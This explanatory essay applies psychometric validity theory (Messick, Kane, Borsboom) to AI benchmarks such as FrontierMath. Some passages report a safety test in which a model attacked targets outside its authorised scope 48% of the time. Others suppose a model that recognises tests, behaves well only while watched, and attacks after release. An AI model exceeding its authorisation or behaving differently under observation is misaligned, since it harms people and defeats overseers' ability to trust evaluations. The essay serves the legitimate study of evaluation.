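# Construct validity and process evidence in AI benchmarks: what follow-up questions can show about a correct answer

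## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different models to compare them. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work like a written exam with an answer sheet. A program or a grader checks each answer, and the share of correct answers becomes the score. Companies print these scores in their launch announcements, and regulators have begun to use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Most readers take the scores as evidence of something broader than performance on the test questions, such as an ability to reason or a tendency to behave safely. But a score depends only on the model's answers, not on how the model reached them.

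### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of items, a way of checking answers, a metric that turns the checks into a number, and the software in which the model runs. All four parts are easy to see in FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains, especially in its hardest part, Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems as the items in the current edition. Two are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the other 41. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. Each author spent some weeks on a small piece of research and then compressed the result into a question whose answer a computer can verify, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

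The model answers by submitting a short computer program that returns the result, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct result earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns none. This check is only as accurate as the answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven.

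The usual metric is plain accuracy. For n items, let sᵢ be 1 if the answer to item i passes the check and 0 if it does not. Then

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

With 41 problems, each one is worth about 2.4 percentage points. A model's score also depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in one run. Over two runs, it solved eight problems, or 17%, at least once.

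The last part is the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. It supplies the instructions and tools and sets the limits. On FrontierMath, for example, the model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The harness can greatly affect the score, so a score strictly describes a model in a particular harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

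In FrontierMath, the model is also instructed to explain its reasoning before it submits an answer, but the explanation earns no points. The benchmark therefore produces a final-answer score, which depends only on whether the answer matches a key or passes a check. Two models that solve the same 40 problems get the same score, even if one derived every result and the other guessed the pattern from numerical experiments.

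### From a score to a claim

In psychology, a construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, and nobody can observe it directly. A score interpretation is a claim about the test taker based on the score. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast constructs with criteria, which one can measure directly, such as the share of questions in a linear algebra textbook that a model answers correctly.

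Their main example uses the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Suppose a model answers 15 of 20 Olympiad questions correctly. The score of 75% is a measurement. Saying that the model is proficient in competition-level algebra is an evaluation, which interprets the score in its context. Finally, someone makes the claim that appears in the headline, that the model has human-level mathematical reasoning.

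Inferring proficiency in algebra from 15 correct answers assumes that the 20 problems are a fair sample of competition algebra, although Olympiad papers also contain geometry, number theory and combinatorics. It also assumes that the success would carry over to new problems. Even if one treats the 20 as a random draw from a larger pool, 15 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 53% to 89% (95% confidence interval). Someone also has to choose a threshold for proficiency.

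Concluding that the model has human-level reasoning is a bigger step. That claim compares the model with people, though no person took the test. It also covers more abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues note that human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), and Olympiad results reveal little about any of them. Finally, proficiency can mean simply getting answers right, but reasoning is a way of getting them, and the 15 correct answers don't show how the model reached them.

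Salaudeen and colleagues still think it reasonable to infer from the same Olympiad results that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two kinds of problem draw on similar techniques. Their general rule is that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. This rule rests on an older idea, which the psychologist Samuel Messick developed most fully, that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score and not of the test alone.

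In practice, there is often a large, unstated gap between what a benchmark tests and what its score is taken to show. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a developer's results table that presents accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as "graduate-level reasoning". In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe their review of more than 400 published benchmarks, in which about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. They connect this with a shift over the past decade from typical tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, which left little to interpret, to targets such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness".

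### Three readings of one score

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. People can interpret the 97.6% in at least three ways.

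The most modest claim is that Astra can solve very hard problems with a single checkable answer, given Python and a generous budget. The score supports this almost directly. The main threat to it is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, which would let the model repeat an answer it had already seen. There is some reason to suspect contamination because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems at the time, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20 as a control. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI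 later removed came from the held-back group, 13 of that group remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. Provided that Epoch AI has continued to hold them back, leaked solutions cannot explain Astra's result.

Another result in the same announcement gives this worry more support. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, but a reader who had seen only the 100% would have expected a much higher score on the second version.

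A more ambitious reading is that Astra reasons in the way the problems call for. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes mathematical reasoning as the main thing FrontierMath was built to test, as distinct from breadth of knowledge, in which models already surpass any single mathematician. But a correct answer can also come from a shortcut, a route that does not use the intended construct. Recalling a leaked item is the crudest example. In a subtler case, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed. This was not cheating, since FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers, and finding the right paper is a real mathematical skill. But the author had set out to test a different skill,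 and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Epoch AI has interpreted FrontierMath scores in more than one way. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did well, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* attributed the result to advances in background knowledge and in carrying out complex computations. For Astra, one expert's comment points towards reasoning. 量子位 reports that Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution came quite close to his own. This is valuable evidence, but it rests on an expert's comparison of a single solution with the one he had in mind. Astra would still have scored 97.6% if it had found a numerical trick for his problem, and his comment doesn't show how it solved the other 39.

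The most ambitious reading is that Astra can do research mathematics. Other tests measure this more directly than Tier 4 does, and their results vary widely. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that had scored 87.8% on Tier 4 in OpenAI's table, solved none. The format is demanding, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five. It did much better on problems closer to a mathematician's daily work. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test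 AI systems on research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, found that Astra answered seven of ten correctly, at a total cost of $36. In October 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call these results "insanely impressive" in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

AI systems do produce new mathematics, but people know this from the mathematics itself. Someone who had only the Tier 4 score could not have predicted whether Astra would solve two of the 68 Erdős problems or fifty. There are also parts of research that none of these tests measure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, their paper on the Erdős benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom stress that it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that for many mathematicians finding the right question is the harder part.

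### What a model can do and what it tends to do

FrontierMath is a capability evaluation: it tests what a model can do. Many safety evaluations test something else, namely what a model tends to do when it is able to do otherwise. OpenAI's announcement prints both kinds in tables of the same form. One of the safety tests gives the model a hacking task that is difficult or impossible and records whether it attacks anything outside the target it has permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0% of the time. (Some tests that developers run for safety reasons are still capability tests. ExploitBench is one, since it measures how much damage a model could do.)

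A good result is therefore stronger evidence of an ability than of a tendency. One success on a hard problem under fair conditions shows that the model can solve it. A tendency is what the model would do across many situations, including ones that nobody has tried. One violation proves that the model sometimes oversteps, but a test with no violations is only a sample of its conduct. The 0% could come from a model that respects the limits of its task or from one that recognised the test and behaved accordingly.

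Safety scores can also lead people to claim more than was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues describe someone who counts harmful outputs in a model's medical advice, concludes that the model is safe in medicine, and then calls it trustworthy or ready for use. Trustworthiness, like reasoning, is a construct, and a count of harmful outputs does not show a model's motives, just as a count of correct answers does not show its methods.

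Evaluators nonetheless score both kinds of test mostly by outcome. A program can check an outcome in seconds and apply the same rule to every model, without giving credit for a fluent but empty explanation. Logs record an attack on a forbidden machine but not a model's intentions. Judging the work itself is slow and expensive. To grade five systems on ten problems, First Proof brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days, and it must do so again for each new batch. Often the outcome is also all that anyone needs, since a proof that passes Lean's checks is valid however the model found it.

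A correct answer alone may not support a claim about how the model reached it, or about untested cases where the method would affect the result. A model that found the right preprint may fail on the next problem if no preprint exists for it. Pantone could judge how Astra reached its answer because he had a written solution and knew the problem well, but readers of benchmark tables rarely have both advantages. A check that takes less work, familiar from oral examinations, is to ask the model why a certain step holds or what would happen to the answer if one condition changed. The replies may not show that the answer came from the intended construct, because they are outputs too, and a model that used a shortcut may still be able to give a textbook explanation.

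## Messick's unified theory of validity

Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists were arguing about whether test scores support the claims people base on them. Armies, schools and employers used tests to decide who was clever, mature or fit for a job, and they treated each score as a sign of something nobody could observe. Samuel Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, was the main author of the theory that grew out of these arguments. The theory now underlies the professional standards for educational and psychological testing in the United States.

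### Content, criterion and construct

From about 1920 to 1950, most testers judged a test's validity by a single number, the correlation between its scores and an outcome they cared about, such as performance at work. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Shepard, 1993, *Evaluating Test Validity*).

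In 1954 the American Psychological Association published standards that divided validity into types, and a 1966 revision reduced them to three. A test had content validity if its items fairly sampled a defined domain, as a good examination samples a syllabus. It had criterion validity if its scores correlated with an outcome outside the test. Construct validity applied to attributes, such as intelligence or anxiety, that no syllabus or outcome could define. In practice, many writers of school tests relied on content alone, and many personnel psychologists relied on correlations.

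Either can mislead without the other. Shepard describes a case in which arm length correlated with how fast people packed goods on an assembly line, but only because of the arbitrary distance at which the examiners had seated them. Experts carefully planned the content of the Advanced Placement examinations, which American pupils take in college-level subjects, yet in several subjects men did relatively better on the multiple-choice parts and women on the essays. The plan gave no basis for explaining this difference or for deciding which part measured the subject better. The claim that FrontierMath tests mathematical reasoning also rests largely on content evidence, since it depends on mathematicians having chosen suitable problems.

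### A construct as a node in a network

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its connections in a nomological network, a set of law-like statements that relate constructs to one another and to observable things. At least some of these connections must lead to observations, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

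They illustrated this with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an examination. That correlation is enough to use X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat at the news too. So the tester checks what else the theory of anxiety predicts. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If X measured ambition, one would expect it to correlate with social class and career aims, but it has almost no correlation with either.

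Psychologists later named the two halves of this pattern convergent evidence, which shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, which shows that it differs from measures of other constructs. Ambition is a rival hypothesis here, meaning another explanation of the same scores. Discriminant evidence is valuable mainly because it can rule out such hypotheses.

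The Gesell School Readiness Screening Test shows what happens without discriminant evidence. American schools used the test to decide which children should wait a year before kindergarten, and its developers presented it as a measure of "developmental maturity". Its scores correlated 0.64 with a set of developmental tasks, which looks like good convergent evidence, but Shepard points out that they also correlated 0.61 with an intelligence test. The scores might just as well reflect intelligence, including what a child had already had the chance to learn. Waiting a year seems sensible for an immature child, but a child who has had few chances to learn probably needs teaching.

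The same reasoning can show how a test's format influences scores. Suppose a researcher tests a group of models on reasoning and factual knowledge, using both multiple-choice and open questions for each. If the two multiple-choice scores correlate more strongly than the two reasoning scores, the format is affecting the results more than reasoning is.

Cronbach and Meehl also treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how to put rough bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, then creativity accounts for at least 0.60²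 = 36% of the variation and at most 100% − 16% = 84%. The lower bound is tentative because the test and the laboratory task might also share something irrelevant to creativity.

### Messick's definition

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for cases in which no adequate criterion or domain was available. Messick (1987), in the report *Validity*, treated it as the only type of validity. He expanded on this view in a 1989 handbook chapter and gave a shorter account in 1995.

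Messick argued that the older types, content and criterion validity, each give incomplete evidence about what a score means. Experts who approve the items judge the test, but they don't learn what test takers do with those items. A correlation between scores and an outcome needs an explanation, and the outcome measure needs validating too, since a supervisor's ratings may be as biased as the test. Messick also objected that the old division left out the values behind an interpretation and the social effects of acting on it.

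In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick defines validity as "an overall evaluative judgment" of how far "empirical evidence and theoretical rationales support the adequacy and appropriateness of interpretations and actions" based on test scores or other assessments. The support for an interpretation can therefore be stronger or weaker, and it can change as more evidence comes in.

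Validity is also a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. Messick reasoned that a score depends on the person responding and the circumstances as well as the items. A benchmark result of 90% can therefore support a claim about one model but not the same claim about another that was trained on the answers. Validity also depends on how the scores are used. Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016) gives the example of an intelligence test that might be good enough for research on the effects of prenatal alcohol exposure but not for placing children in special education. Saying "this benchmark is valid" is therefore incomplete without specifying the claim and the purpose.

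### Six aspects of the evidence

Messick sorted the evidence into six aspects. They overlap, and he did not intend them as six new types of validity.

The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and cover its important parts. Developers of a mathematical reasoning benchmark would have to define what such reasoning includes and show that their problems sample all of it, including the parts that are hard to score automatically. The substantive aspect concerns the processes behind the answers. For this aspect, the developers would need evidence that models use reasoning to reach the answers that earn points.

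The structural aspect requires the scoring to match how the parts of the construct combine. A safety benchmark that averages over ten equally weighted kinds of misuse would need a justification for averaging, since a model could score 90% while failing completely on one kind, such as help with weapons.

Generalizability is how far the meaning of a score extends to other tasks, occasions, settings and groups of test takers. For a benchmark score to generalize, results would have to be similar with new problems, reworded instructions and a different harness. Changing the harness alone gave GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Messick also noted that depth conflicts with breadth, because long tasks reveal more about each performance but testers can give fewer of them, as with FrontierMath Tier 4.

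The external aspect is how scores relate to other measures and to behaviour outside the test. Scores on a reasoning benchmark should correlate with other measures of reasoning and with success in real mathematical work, and less strongly with tests of factual recall. The consequential aspect covers the intended and unintended effects of acting on the scores. For example, once customers and regulators rely on a benchmark, someone would have to check whether developers have begun to train for its format and neglect other abilities.

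Messick considered no single form of evidence compulsory and accepted that testers often have to do without one, as long as they can argue convincingly that the rest supports their interpretation and counts against rival ones. On this view, a benchmark score can support a claim about reasoning without evidence about the substantive aspect, but only if the other evidence makes shortcuts an unlikely explanation.

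### The matrix and Shepard's criticism

Messick also arranged validity in a two-by-two table. The rows are grounds for justifying a test, and the columns are what people do with its scores.

| | Interpreting scores | Using scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and usefulness for the purpose |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus the values that the interpretation implies | All of these, plus social consequences |

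The lower left cell, which is the least obvious, concerns the associations that come with a label. Calling a GPQA score "graduate-level reasoning", for instance, encourages people to trust a model with a graduate's work.

Shepard agreed with Messick's ideas but thought his table undermined them, and by 2016 she was calling it a mistake. Because the table put evidence and consequences in separate rows, a researcher could settle the "scientific" questions first and never reach the ones about consequences. The term construct validity seemed to name both one cell and the whole table. The table also didn't show which questions were essential, so testers facing an endless list of them might collect a little evidence of any kind and stop.

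In 1995 Messick conceded that the distinctions were fuzzy, which he attributed to dividing a single concept. He put construct validity in every cell to stress that validity is unified. This answers the complaint about the name, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to study first.

### Kane's argument-based approach

Michael Kane, another validity theorist, proposed a way to decide which evidence to collect. The tester writes down the conclusion people will draw from the scores, lists every assumption needed to get from the scores to that conclusion, and looks for evidence about the most doubtful ones.

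Kane's 1992 example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. Shepard lists seven assumptions behind this placement, including that calculus requires these algebraic skills, that the test covers them, that the remedial course teaches them, and that strong students would gain little from that course. The last two are not about the test items, but the placement makes no sense if either is false. Shepard remarks that no number of studies of the test's content can make up for a lack of evidence that the remedial course works.

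The same exercise is useful for AI. Suppose a research group wants to give some of its work to a model because the model scored high on Tier 4. The group is assuming that the answer key is correct, that the answers did not leak, that the model would do as well on fresh problems of the same kind, and that the group's work consists largely of such problems. The last assumption is probably the weakest, since much of research is finding the right question. Testing the model on another hundred problems with checkable answers would not strengthen that assumption.

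Messick replied that an argument can be incomplete. In his list, Kane did not question the use of a total score, which lets a student offset weakness in one necessary skill with strength in another. Messick therefore recommended his six aspects as a checklist for assumptions the tester has overlooked. The two methods work well together because the tester can use the checklist to find gaps and Kane's ranking to decide which to fill first.

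### Whether social consequences belong to validity

Many specialists have objected to the consequential aspect. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Cizek argues that the word validity has come to cover two incompatible concerns: how well the evidence supports the intended meaning of a score, and how well it supports a use of the score. He treats whether an admissions test measures preparation for college as a question of validity, and whether colleges should use it to select students as a separate question, which he calls justification.

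Shepard replied that a score's meaning and its use are hard to separate in practice, because the intended use determines which evidence about meaning a tester needs. She also argued that judges, parents and officials take "valid" to mean fit for the purpose, so a narrower technical meaning would mislead them. In 1972 a California court stopped schools from using intelligence tests to place Black children in classes for pupils labelled "educable mentally retarded". Even if the tests measured intelligence well enough for some other purpose, they did not identify children who would be better off in those classes.

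Messick held that a harmful consequence makes the use of a test invalid only if the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement, because the test leaves out part of the construct or its scores reflect something irrelevant. This position was narrower than many critics assumed. Harm that follows from an accurate score is a problem of social policy. Suppose a model never attacks an unauthorised target in testing because it recognises the test. The company therefore removes its monitoring, and the model attacks such a target after release. This is a failure of validity, because the score did not mean what the company thought. If an accurate test instead leads a company to withhold a model that a hospital badly needed, the hospital is harmed but the measurement is sound.

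This dispute matters little for deciding whether correct answers show reasoning, because Cizek and Shepard both require evidence for what the score means.

### Borsboom's causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) challenged Messick's theory more fundamentally in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a yes-or-no fact about the world, whereas Messick treated it as a judgement about evidence. A network of correlations cannot establish validity, since two tests may correlate without either measuring what its name suggests. They therefore argue that researchers should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores.

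Shepard objected that test scores usually have several causes. If intelligence and practice on similar questions both raise scores on an intelligence test, the test meets the two conditions, yet most people would dispute its validity. Borsboom and colleagues partly accepted this consequence. They wrote that a test can be valid in their sense and still be biased, unreliable or poor at prediction, and they treated those faults under other concepts.

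The objection applies strongly to AI. Suppose differences in reasoning ability cause some of the differences between models' scores on a benchmark, and leaked answers cause the rest. The benchmark is valid on the causal definition, but a reader interpreting one model's 95% needs to know how much of it came from each cause, which is a question of degree. The causal account is more useful as advice about research, because it leads researchers to study how the scores came about.

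### What each account requires of an AI evaluation

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three approaches as foundations for testing language models, using reasoning as his example.

On the causal account, researchers would have to show that reasoning exists inside the model and produces its answers. The obvious method is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour. Freiesleben finds its results too narrow so far. Researchers have traced mechanisms for addition and facts about particular places, but they have not isolated anything as broad as reasoning.

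Freiesleben calls the approach of Messick and Kane the inferential account. It requires evidence for each step from the score to the claim and its use, and it avoids the question of whether a model really possesses reasoning. He complains that it also offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means, although every later step depends on that.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account of Cronbach and Meehl, under which researchers would write down the network before building any benchmark. For reasoning, he suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities in which narrow tasks make up broad abilities and a general factor links these. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. They would then compare scores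 across many models to test the network's predictions, for example that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. If the results contradict the network, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

This is good advice for anyone designing a benchmark, but it is limited as a guide to interpreting correct answers. Models trained on more data with more computing power tend to improve at almost everything, including recall of training material. Two reasoning benchmarks could therefore correlate strongly even if many of the correct answers on both came from recall. This makes convergent evidence easy to obtain, while discriminant evidence is harder to get and more informative. Neither kind of evidence shows how a particular model reached a particular answer. Freiesleben notes that other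 writers treat the three accounts as complementary, and it seems sensible to use a network to define the construct, an argument to connect the score with a claim, and research on causes wherever possible.

### From people to models

Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour or performance, whether of people, groups, situations, objects or institutions. His examples include the solidarity of a group, the quality of artistic products and a school's dropout rate. A language model's accuracy on a set of problems is also a score in this sense, so his definition of validity applies to it.

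The usual evidence is harder to transfer to AI models. Most of it consists of patterns across large numbers of people, who have broadly similar brains and similar limits on memory and attention, so a relation that holds for thousands of them will probably hold for the next person too. There are far fewer models to study. If two benchmarks correlate 0.50, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000 people, but about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 models. Even that wide interval assumes the models are independent, but many are successive versions of one another or learned from much the same text. A new model may also work differently enough that the old pattern no longer applies.

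The plausible rival hypotheses also change. Someone who designs an intelligence test for people can usually ignore the possibility that a candidate has memorised thousands of published test items. For a model trained on much of the internet, memorisation is one of the first explanations to check. Decades of research on how people perform on an intelligence test therefore give little support to interpreting a model's score in the same way. Freiesleben accepts that a theory of human abilities may be wrong for models, but he would still begin with one, because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense.

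Messick's definition of validity and his demand that evidence exclude rival explanations also apply to AI models, but researchers have to gather the evidence again, perhaps for each new family of models. They have some advantages over researchers who test people. They can give one model hundreds of tests without tiring it, repeat a question from the same starting point, or train a copy on the test items to see how its answers change.

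## Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance in AI benchmarks

Messick grouped the ways a score can mislead into two threats. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also vary systematically with something other than the construct. A driving test in an empty car park underrepresents driving, because candidates never meet traffic. If the examiner also gives instructions in a language that some candidates barely speak, the results will vary with their command of that language, which is irrelevant to driving.

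One test can therefore have both problems, and Messick held that every test does to some degree. Developers can correct underrepresentation by adding tasks, but they have to remove an irrelevant influence or measure it separately. Sometimes correcting one problem causes the other. For example, a mathematics benchmark that accepts only numerical answers doesn't test proof. If its developers add proofs and use a language model to grade them, the scores may start to depend on whether a model writes in a style the grader scores higher.

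### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

An irrelevant influence can raise or lower a score. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a test harder for some people for reasons unrelated to the construct. If a science test has long, wordy questions, a pupil who knows the science but reads slowly will score too low. Construct-irrelevant easiness lets some people answer correctly without relying on the construct. Messick's examples are a reading comprehension passage that a pupil already knows well and a sight-reading exercise that a musician has already practised. In both cases, the score is too high as a measure of the skill being tested.

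Both happen to language models. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. This is a pure case of irrelevant easiness, and it can distort the ranking, because an agent that tries to help but changes the wrong booking may score below one that never acts.

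The same habit can also make some items harder for a model and others easier. One test in *bAbI*, an old set of simple reasoning tests, gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and then asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed which of these items the same models tended to get right. The items fell into groups that matched their answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The answer word should have made no difference if the test measured only deduction. Some models apparently favoured particular animals, perhaps because people commonly fear wolves. A model that favours "wolf" does better on the wolf items and worse on the sheep items, and its total score may hide both effects.

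Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Messick called this question tricky and contentious, and gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant to a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted and that includes both knowledge and communication.

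### What leaked items do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and 40 of them leaked into a model's training data along with their answers. The model recalls all 40 leaked answers and solves 36 of the other 60 items. It scores 76%, although it can solve only 60% of problems of this kind when it hasn't seen the answers.

In general, if L is the share of leaked items and p is the share of unseen items that a model can solve, then

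score = L + (1 − L) × p.

If a model recalls every leaked answer and the leaked items are as hard as the others, leakage inflates its score by L × (1 − p), where L is the share of items that leaked and p is the model's accuracy without leakage. Weaker models gain more because they would have failed more of the leaked items.

| Share of unseen items solved | Score with no leak | Score with 40 leaked items | Inflation |
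|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 58% | 28 points |
| 60% | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 4 points |

"Variance" here refers to differences between test takers. If leakage raised every model's score by ten points, it would add no variance, and the ranking and the gaps between models would stay the same. But any claim about the level of ability would be wrong, such as the claim that a model solves three quarters of problems like these or has reached the level of a human expert.

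In the table, every model has memorised the same 40 items. The models are still in the correct order, but the gaps between their scores have shrunk to 60% of their true size. Rankings become unreliable once models have seen different items. A model that can solve 70% of the problems and has seen none of them scores 70%, so it ranks below the weaker model that scores 76%.

Uniform leakage is also hard to detect with the correlations validity researchers usually rely on. When L is the same for every model, the score is a linear function of p, so it has the same correlation as p with any other measure. A network of correlations like the one Freiesleben proposes could look perfect even if every score in it were too high. To detect uniform leakage, researchers need to compare leaked items with fresh ones, as Epoch AI did with the FrontierMath problems it had held back from OpenAI.

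### How developers choose what to test

A benchmark's developers must define its construct before anyone can tell whether the benchmark leaves part of it out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the review of published benchmarks that found so many unclear definitions. The review began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

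Of these papers, 78.2% defined the construct their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. In 61.2% of cases, the construct combined several abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, may include recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right structure, and a single total score does not show which of these a model lacks.

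Developers also often chose tasks for convenience. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 28.5% used only tasks invented for testing, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses them provides little evidence of how well a model handles numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

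The review also found likely sources of irrelevant difficulty. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could produce the right answer but get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted papers that only argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

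These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers may well have differed on judgements such as whether a definition is "contested". A paper that does not discuss validity can still present a good test, but its readers have to find the evidence themselves.

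### Missing questions about loss of control

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, calls for evaluations to cover 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that may contribute to large-scale risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 194,955 benchmark questions by which of these capabilities and tendencies each question tested.

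They found no questions at all about three capabilities central to losing control of an AI system: evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and carrying out AI research on its own. Five questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. Coverage was much heavier elsewhere. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions bore on the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact, and 31.2% on unreliable performance. (A question could have several labels.)

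A large number of questions did not guarantee good coverage either. The labelling counted most factual questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is false information, but not knowing a fact is different from inventing a source. The 813 questions about misalignment with human values were mostly examination questions on ethical theory, which a model could answer correctly while still deceiving its users.

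Caban is too broad in citing the three zeros as a finding about all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues examined six question-and-answer collections, including BBQ, a test of social bias, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice examination questions. They deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics. Questions with fixed answers are also a poor way to test whether a model evades oversight, because evasion happens over a series of actions. Other tests do record such actions, including the one in OpenAI's announcement that tracks attacks on unauthorised targets.

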